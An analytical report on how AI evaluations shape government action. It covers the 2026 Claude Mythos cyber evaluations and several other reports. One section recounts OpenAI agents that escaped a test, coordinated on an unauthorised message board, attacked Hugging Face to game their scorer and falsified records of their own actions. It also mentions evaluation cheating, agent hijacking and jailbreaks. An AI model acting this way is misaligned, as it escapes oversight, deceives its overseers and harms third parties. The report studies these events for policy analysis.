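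Cash, one of the framework's original authors, revisited it with Belloy in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge and Action* (2020). They considered four pressures on it: problems that connect local and global decisions, demands for equity, new digital technology, and "post-truth" politics. They tentatively concluded that the framework was still useful. They also proposed hypotheses but did not test them. One was that institutions linking local and global decisions would make jointly produced knowledge more salient, credible and legitimate.

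In the peer reviews, which the journal published, one reviewer warned that the draft could read as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework" and that it said little about institutional barriers. The reviewer observed that people can do everything right when they produce knowledge together and still fail because of decisions made higher up. Cash and Belloy added material on both points. The reviewer also doubted that open processes and clear communication would win over people whose values lead them to reject the science. This is a serious limit for AI evaluators too, because a better-run test may do little to persuade a government that has already decided AI safety is a distraction.

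### Which parts carry over to AI evaluations?

**Secrecy.** The Harvard project left out private advice, so its cases provide no evidence about confidential briefings, including any based on secret testing in the United States. An official who receives such a briefing still has to decide whether it is relevant and whether to believe it. But outside experts cannot endorse or attack a report they have not seen, so the official has to rely more on the testers' reputation. People who do not know about a test also cannot object that it was unfair, so legitimacy may become a problem only later, if the government restricts a model and has to explain why.

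The IPCC draws on a large body of research, so one bad study should rarely change its conclusions. An AI evaluation often consists of new results from one team on one model, and a single bad choice, such as too small a token budget, can make the main finding wrong. The framework's account of credibility still applies, but there is less other evidence to offset a mistake. Salience may be easier to achieve, because a minister can see at once why it matters whether a model already on sale can attack a company's network. The relevance of a global review of biodiversity research is less obvious.

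AI testers can have much less time than the IPCC, which has produced six main reports since 1988. An outside tester may have a model for less than a week, as the AI Security Institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too short for users to shape the questions if the conversation starts when the model arrives, so it has to take place between tests. A banking regulator and an institute could agree in advance which systems matter to banks, what result would worry the regulator and whom the testers should call. The institute therefore has to build influence gradually, through a relationship with its users that continues from one report to the next.

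AI evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model, and the developer can refuse or limit the time, tools and model versions available to them. Climate scientists don't need comparable permission to measure the atmosphere. Under the framework, a developer that helped design a test may find its results harder to reject, just as a power company in Eastern Europe would struggle to dismiss a cost estimate based on its own figures. But power companies did not normally control whether an assessment could take place. Readers of an AI report have to ask what the developer prevented the testers from seeing, and the environmental cases offer little help with that question.

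### Is drug approval a closer model?

Drug approval resembles AI evaluation in several of these respects. A company brings one product to the regulator, runs or pays for most of the trials itself, and submits some data that the public does not see. But drug regulators have much more power, because a company generally cannot sell a new medicine until they approve it. A body like the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and needs the company's cooperation.

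A drug regulator has to decide on each application, so the law makes the trial results salient, and the argument is mostly about whether they are sound. Nobody has to act on an AI institute's report unless a law requires it. AI institutes can therefore learn more from drug approval about making tests believable, for example by fixing the method and the measure of success in advance, and more from environmental assessment about reaching officials who are free to do nothing. If a government gained the power to block the release of AI models and had to use test results to decide, the comparison with drug approval would fit better.

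Even in medicine, good trials do not settle every policy question. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* compares how the World Health Organization (WHO) made policy on two ways of giving preventive malaria drugs, one for infants and one for children during the malaria season. The Gates Foundation funded studies of both. The researchers interviewed 29 people from the foundation, the research institutions, WHO staff and WHO expert committees, who viewed one policy process badly and the other well. Because the funder and the international body were the same in both cases, differences in the process plausibly explain part of this contrast. However, the treatments and the evidence for them also differed, and the interviewees already knew how each case had turned out, which may have affected their views.

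### The International AI Safety Report

The closest AI counterpart to an environmental assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research across the whole field instead of testing one model. The report came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, and its first full edition was published for the 2025 Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations.

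The writers could use research that had not been peer reviewed. They chose sources for their originality and impact, and for how openly each explained its methods, its limitations and opposing views. This rule is sensible because much of the evidence in the field first appears in company documents, but readers must trust the writers' selection more than if every source had been peer reviewed.

Governments also commit themselves less to the AI report than to IPCC reports. In the IPCC process, governments nominate experts and help to set the scope, and outside reviewers comment on several drafts. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, though the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in later negotiations. Nominating someone to the AI report's panel does not commit a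 government to the panel's findings, although Bommasani describes the report as having the "endorsement of 30 nations".

Political interest in the subject also changed while the experts were writing. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. A report on safety was therefore less salient to the American delegation when it appeared than when governments had asked for it, for reasons unrelated to its science. A second edition followed in 2026.

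There is little evidence that the report has changed any government's decision. Bommasani, who co-wrote the first edition and so is not an independent judge, considers it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy but gives no example of a decision that it changed. The report may have gradually changed which risks officials recognise and what vocabulary they use, as sea-level projections did in Maine and Hawai'i. Showing this would require records of officials' views from before and after publication.

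### Does AI lack a way to form a scientific consensus?

Bommasani argues that AI policy has many sources of evidence and at least one good way to summarise it, but no established process for researchers to reach general agreement. The International AI Safety Report identifies existing agreement. Creating new agreement would take repeated meetings and debate, which Bommasani thinks would add too much to the writers' work.

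The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. They also disagree about how a law should identify the models it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Some researchers support such thresholds, some think computation is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures.

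Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to fill the gap. It could start with a standing working group, a category for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after. The model for handling disagreement is the IPCC, whose authors discuss a point until they agree instead of voting on it. If they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and may set out the competing interpretations.

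Bommasani argues that people with opposed forecasts can still agree on how to measure something. This is a reply to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, since some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and others expect an important but normal technology. Bommasani adds that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first. For example, the Safety Report states that experts broadly agree that openly released models should be judged by the risk they add to what already exists, though they disagree about how large that added risk is.

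This reply is more convincing for methods than for results. Researchers could take a year or two to agree on how many attempts a cyber test should allow or when a flag obtained by cheating should count, but they could not spend that long on the results for each new model. An agreed method would still help an official judge a new result, because the official could ask whether the testers had followed it. It would also remove one easy way for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

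NeurIPS may not be the right host. It depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the rules that a consensus might support. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this conflict of interest as it already manages those of peer reviewers. But the conference can't step aside from its main funders the way a reviewer can from a single paper. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, inspired partly by the IPCC. Bommasani was unsure what the panel would do, and thought that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize its role.

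Critics of the IPCC argue that its search for consensus favours expected, quantifiable outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A panel on dangerous capabilities that published only what all its members accepted could therefore leave out the possibilities a minister most needs to consider. To avoid this, it would have to report minority views as well, with the evidence for them and an estimate of how likely each is to be correct.

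## Why did governments act on the Claude Mythos evaluations in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Over the next two months, British ministers wrote to business leaders about the model, and President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The evaluations came out about a week apart, so the timing of the governments' actions helps show which evaluation, if either, officials were acting on.

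### The order of events

Some of the reaction came before AISI had published anything:

- On 29 March, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.
- About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies about the security of AI models, according to a CNBC story relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).
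- On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model. The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large US banks to the Treasury to warn them about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) placed the meeting on the Tuesday of that week, and a law firm's memo, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), gives the same date.
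- On 12 April, the Financial Times reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and major banks. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic's latest AI model* (2026) repeated the story but could not immediately verify it.

The rest came afterwards:

- By 14 April, AISI had published its evaluation, and the trade press was covering it in articles such as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.
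- On 15 April, two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, cited AISI's tests in an open letter to business leaders.
- In the same week, the White House budget office told departments that it was preparing to let federal agencies use a version of Mythos, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- On 6 May, a White House adviser said that the administration was considering an executive order, and Trump signed one on 2 June.

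The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s published report therefore cannot explain the American bank meeting or the start of the British talks. British officials could still have known the results before publication, because AISI describes its work on the model as "pre-deployment testing" and works closely with the NCSC.

Anthropic's published report can't explain the earliest American activity either. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. The most senior American officials seem to have been warned privately before the report was published. This is similar to what the Harvard researchers found, that officials often learn an assessment's results before the report comes out.

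### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners would use it to find and fix flaws before similar models became common. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. Its main claim was that the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

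*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical report, explains the method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code and run experiments. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each finding was real and important. The researchers looked for unknown flaws partly because Mythos Preview had almost reached the top scores on their existing benchmarks. Unknown flaws also have the advantage that a model cannot have memorised them.

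One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

The report also covers exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability, and the model's skill at combining exploits into complete attacks, had worried them most and were a main reason for restricting the release.

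Outsiders could check only a small part of this. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the others would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents they were withholding. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April, though a match would not show that the flaw was serious.

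Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this rate held for the remaining findings, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

### What the institute found

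The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out an attack, not whether it could find unknown flaws in real software. AISI explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access. In the main results, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and completed "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the test ranges had no active defenders, AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

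Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range and reported on 30 April that it had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that defenders were losing their head start. But a difference of one success in ten attempts is almost no evidence of which model is better, and AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 had risen to 3 of 10 by its next report in May.

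In that report, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", the industrial range the first version could not finish. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. If so, British ministers were citing results for a weaker model than the one already in use.

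Cheating could have inflated the scores, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described in July, but it probably does not explain Mythos Preview's lead. The Decoder reports that the model cheated in 7.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the five models in that study.

### How the two reports compare

Nobody recorded how officials rated either report when they first saw it, so we can only infer each report's salience, credibility and legitimacy from its contents and who produced it.

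Anthropic's report was highly relevant to anyone responsible for a large computer network because it concerned software that almost every organisation uses. It was also urgent, since Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon. Its credibility was mixed. The report explained its method in detail and described a few software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, but readers had to trust Anthropic's claims about thousands of others.

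The Mythos evaluations were weakest on legitimacy, because Anthropic alone chose who would receive the model and left out some of the public bodies responsible for defending against it. Anthropic briefed CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, but the agency still had no access two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described the subject as a "hot potato" for Trump's officials.

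AISI's report was more useful to an ordinary British company, whose systems were more like the small, weakly defended one it described and which could follow its advice. It was less informative for a large bank, which has the active defenders that the test left out. The report was credible because its testers did not work for the developer, it compared the model with earlier ones, and it stated the limits plainly. AISI had no product to sell, so British readers had less reason to suspect its motives, although it still needed Anthropic's permission to test the model. AISI is also part of the department run by Liz Kendall, one of the ministers who cited the report, so she was relying on her own staff.

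The American response fits poorly with the claim that a report needs all three judgements. Parts of the US government openly distrusted Anthropic, yet Bessent acted on its warning on the day of the announcement. The Treasury may never have shared the Pentagon's view of the company, or Powell may have given the warning the legitimacy that Anthropic lacked. People familiar with the bank meeting told Bloomberg that his presence was a sign of concern for the financial system, unconnected to the administration's clashes with Anthropic. Officials may also demand less from a warning when acting on it requires only a meeting.

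### Was the announcement publicity?

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Other critics recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous for general release. *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, sets these objections against AISI's record of testing models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI had tested seven earlier models on the same two ranges before Anthropic's announcement, so it could show that Mythos Preview got further than its predecessors. Anthropic had not picked the test, which matters because a company can choose benchmarks that flatter its product.

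The comparison is less uniform than the law firm suggests. AISI made its tests harder as models improved from 2023 to 2026, and it gave some older models fewer tokens or a different number of attempts. More importantly, AISI did not test the claim LeCun was attacking, that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding unknown flaws.

Epoch AI examined that claim separately and found the evidence less clear. Across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and plausibly anywhere from 3 to 13 months ahead. Its ability to find flaws was harder to judge. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and an older model with the same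 budget might have found many of the same flaws.

The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than those tools did.

The critics were therefore partly right about finding flaws, but wrong if they meant that nothing important had changed. Anthropic's motives are a separate question, because a company can want publicity and still tell the truth, and no test can settle that question. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) defended the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

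### Other explanations for the response

Anthropic's decision to hold back the model may have persuaded officials more than anything in its report. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for a bluffer. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning and still sold the model.

Anthropic gave up less than it seems by restricting Claude Mythos, because the restriction brought it a great deal of attention and its partners would pay for the model once they had used up their free allowance. American officials also treated the restriction partly as a concession to them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out".

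GPT-5.5 is a rough comparison. It scored almost as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, and OpenAI launched it without a similar restriction. Six days after AISI's report on GPT-5.5, Hassett explained why the government might need an executive order, and he named Mythos. That fits the idea that the restriction mattered more than the score. But Mythos came first, and the second model to pass a test is usually less newsworthy than the first, however its developer releases it.

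Banks had their own reasons to take the evaluations seriously. They depend on the operating systems and browsers in which the model had found flaws, although Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's examples concerned a bank's own systems. In one example, a hacker's website could read data from another site open in the same browser, such as the victim's bank. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, said in May that cybersecurity had been the bank's biggest risk "for years", according to Fortune. Regulators already required banks to hold some capital against operational risks such as cyberattacks.

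Officials and bankers also had existing ways to meet. Many of the American executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. In Britain, the talks took place in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which includes the financial regulators, the NCSC and eight of the biggest banks, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic's Mythos*. These arrangements help explain why financial regulators reacted before other parts of government and did not wait for independent tests.

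Having advice ready to use also helped the British ministers move quickly. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government's Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They said these were the same measures the government recommended against traditional attacks. Kendall's department and the NCSC had begun campaigning for the certificate in February, according to Professional Security, so ministers could use the news about Mythos to promote an existing policy instead of designing a new one.

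Two details suggest that the ministers' use of AISI's findings in their letter was more than symbolic. They described the model as "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", a comparison that only a body that had tested earlier models could have given them. They also wrote that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI's published evaluation contained no doubling time, so the ministers or their staff must have received the figure some other way.

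The ministers' doubling time of four months was slightly shorter than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. Over a year, that is the difference between eightfold and about sixfold growth. The ministers may have rounded the figure or seen a newer estimate that included Mythos.

They left out AISI's most important qualification, that the simulated networks had no active defenders. In a speech later that month, published by the UK government (2026), Jarvis repeated Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of flaws. The communications regulator, Ofcom, linked to AISI's evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services. Natalie Black, who signed it, told them to follow the NCSC's advice and said Ofcom would check on their progress. Her letter is better evidence of influence than a mention in a speech, because a regulator passed the report to companies it supervises and promised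 to follow up. But it also links to the ministers' letter, so Ofcom may have been following the ministers rather than AISI.

The existence of ready-made advice explains the speed and content of the British letter, but not the American bank meeting. The private warnings and the banks' existing fear of cyberattacks are more plausible causes of that meeting. The restriction on the model could also have contributed to the response in both countries.

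Officials also wanted to use the model. Within days of the announcement, the White House budget office was arranging access for federal agencies, while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. A model that finds flaws can help a government protect its networks, which gave officials a reason to engage with Anthropic even if they doubted its more alarming claims. An evaluation of a purely harmful ability would not offer them the same benefit.

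### What prompted the American executive order?

The official documents do not answer this question. In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump's stated reason is that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", and the order names no company, model or evaluation. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is equally general.

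Hassett's interview with Fox Business on 6 May is the best evidence on the record. He said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) also quotes this comparison to US drug approval. Fortune quotes him more fully, including the words "Mythos is the first." His words connect the order to the model, but not to either report.

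Journalists report that Mythos was part of the reason the administration acted. *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal, reports that the model led the administration to speed up AI policy work already under way. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was leading this work and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, writes that Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft of the executive order.

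Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in late May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft order and worried about competition with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had told him personally that he objected to a provision giving companies a 90-day timeline for submitting their models. The final order cut the period of government access to at most 30 days, made access voluntary, and ruled out using its provisions to create a licensing system. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

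| | Hassett's description, 6 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers prove that a model is safe | Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Obligation | A required process, like drug approval | Voluntary, with no licensing |

Some of what remained in the order closely matches Anthropic's account of the problem. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and Anthropic had just reported thousands of unfixed flaws. It directed officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence. Under the order, the government and developers would choose "trusted partners" to receive powerful models early, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and a secret procedure would determine which models qualified. This resemblance is evidence that Anthropic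 influenced how officials understood the problem, but they could have learned the same points from briefings or the news rather than from the technical report.

There is little sign that AISI's evaluation affected the order. American journalists used it, and Fortune quoted its description of the model as a "step up" in a story about Wiles's meeting with Amodei. But neither the order nor Hassett's public explanations mention the evaluation.

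*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that developers rather than the federal government were driving the policy debate. Mythos had seemed about to dramatically change the administration's approach, but the order kept that approach largely intact. News of the model probably led the administration to issue the order sooner and focus it on cybersecurity, while the industry's objections and Trump's concern about China limited what the administration asked of developers.

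The administration's restraint ended in mid-June, when it used export controls to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defense One (2026) called this an effective ban. Anthropic had presented its models' hacking ability as a chance to strengthen American defences. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

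## What happened to other evaluation reports?

The Mythos evaluations reached officials together with private warnings and a developer's decision to hold back its best model, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the reports themselves. Four other reports, published between September 2025 and November 2026, offer a comparison:

- the British institute's summary of two years of testing
- the US centre's comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones
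- an investigation of OpenAI's agents by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit
- a test of four chatbots' safeguards by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress

Officials cited or discussed the work in all four cases, but there is no public evidence that any of these reports changed a law or regulation.

### The British institute's trends report

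The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025. The institute wrote it for governments, companies and the public all at once. It pooled results on models released between 2022 and October 2025, usually from ten attempts at each task. The main findings were:

- Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
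- The length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.
- Testers got past the safeguards of every system, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier.
- Success on tests of self-replication, the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute had no evidence of a model attempting this unprompted.

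In biology, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have, making them about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times. Writing instructions is also easier than following them, as novices found in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

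The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said officials would use the report to "inform policy decisions" and guide their work with developers, but it named no particular decision. The press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, added that the report was not meant to recommend policies, predict the future or assess real-world risks. This caution probably made the report more credible, because readers could not easily accuse the AI Security Institute of shaping its results to suit a policy. But the report gave ministers nothing specific to decide, and regulators could not use it against a particular developer because the institute had chosen not to compare named models.

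The press release was also more reassuring than the report. It discussed improvements in safeguards first and dangerous abilities later. It also presented the 40-fold increase as a general improvement between generations of models, although the institute had compared only two models, on certain kinds of harmful request.

Ministers seem to have used one number from the trends report. In April 2026 they told business leaders that the doubling time had fallen from eight months to four. The eight-month figure matches the report, though the institute's staff may have supplied it directly. The institute had called that figure an upper bound and had based it on the length of task at which models succeed half the time. Its later work on cyber tasks used a success rate of 80%, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from the change in method.

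According to the factsheet, test results also feed into the institute's regular contact with developers and security agencies, and developers use them to strengthen safeguards. Outsiders cannot check this, but if it is true, the tests had most of their effect before the report came out.

### The US centre's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US centre, then called CAISI, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked it that July to study Chinese models, including how closely their answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The likely readers were federal agencies and American companies choosing which models to use.

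The centre ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. When the centre used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models and did worse on most tests of ability.

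Critics could reasonably argue that the evaluation served trade policy. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and controls the sale of advanced chips to China. The evaluation compared prices and download numbers, which are more relevant to competition than to danger. It checked for the Chinese government's narratives but not for those of other governments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

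There is also a good case for the work. An agency that lets an AI agent read its email needs to know how easily an outsider could take control of the agent, wherever the developer is based. The centre gave the American models the same security tests, so readers could compare the results. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the centre did not need the company's permission and other researchers could repeat much of the testing. The centre later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

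A political motive gives readers outside the US government a reason to doubt the choice of tests, though it does not make the hijacking result wrong. A foreign ministry could accept the security figures and still object that the centre had set out to make one country's products look bad. The centre has since stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders can't check whether it treats American models as critically.

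Lutnick's statement is clear evidence of uptake, but it looks like symbolic use. In March 2025, six months before the evaluation, Reuters reported that Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek from government devices. The department therefore already held the view that the evaluation later supported.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved. The three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could redact non-public information. They analysed records of the agents' actions and reasoning, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

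The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated system that would score them. The agents attacked mainly to learn how that system worked. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

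How alarming these numbers seem depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiment, so if there were at least 20,000, the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The overall share may be small only because most agents never found the board.

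#### What Congress did

Congress was already concerned before the investigation came out on 26 August, so the investigation cannot have prompted the letters and the bill that came earlier. OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July and described the agents' cooperation at a security conference on 5 August. By mid-August, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, members of Congress had written to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems.

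Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September. He wrote that Americans deserved to know "the details of what went on" (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had published many of those details two weeks earlier, so Hawley either was not relying on their work or wanted information it left out. He called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about AI's existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate requests for information from Republicans and Democrats.

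The best evidence that Congress used the investigators' expertise is a 30 September hearing of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. METR's president testified about the incident and similar risks across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing let legislators question a witness about METR's findings, but it does not show that the findings changed anyone's mind, since Hawley had already opened an inquiry.

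#### California and the European Commission

California also began its inquiry before it could have read the investigation closely, if at all. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November.

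The opening pages of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* do not name METR. They describe coordinated actions by hundreds of agents, which matches what Wijk and colleagues found but also what OpenAI itself had disclosed. They also include information that the investigators did not publish, such as OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

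The investigation may have been less useful to a prosecutor than to a senator. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, so he needs to show what the company knew and what it failed to do. Wijk and colleagues explained how the agents behaved, but they focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents or how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry.

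The European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed in early December. The plan reportedly followed the two companies' own disclosures that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. This suggests that the incidents prompted the plan, and there is no sign so far that METR's findings were decisive.

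### GAO's tests of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who was then the senior minority member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to study the malicious use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of the four most-used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With advice from experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

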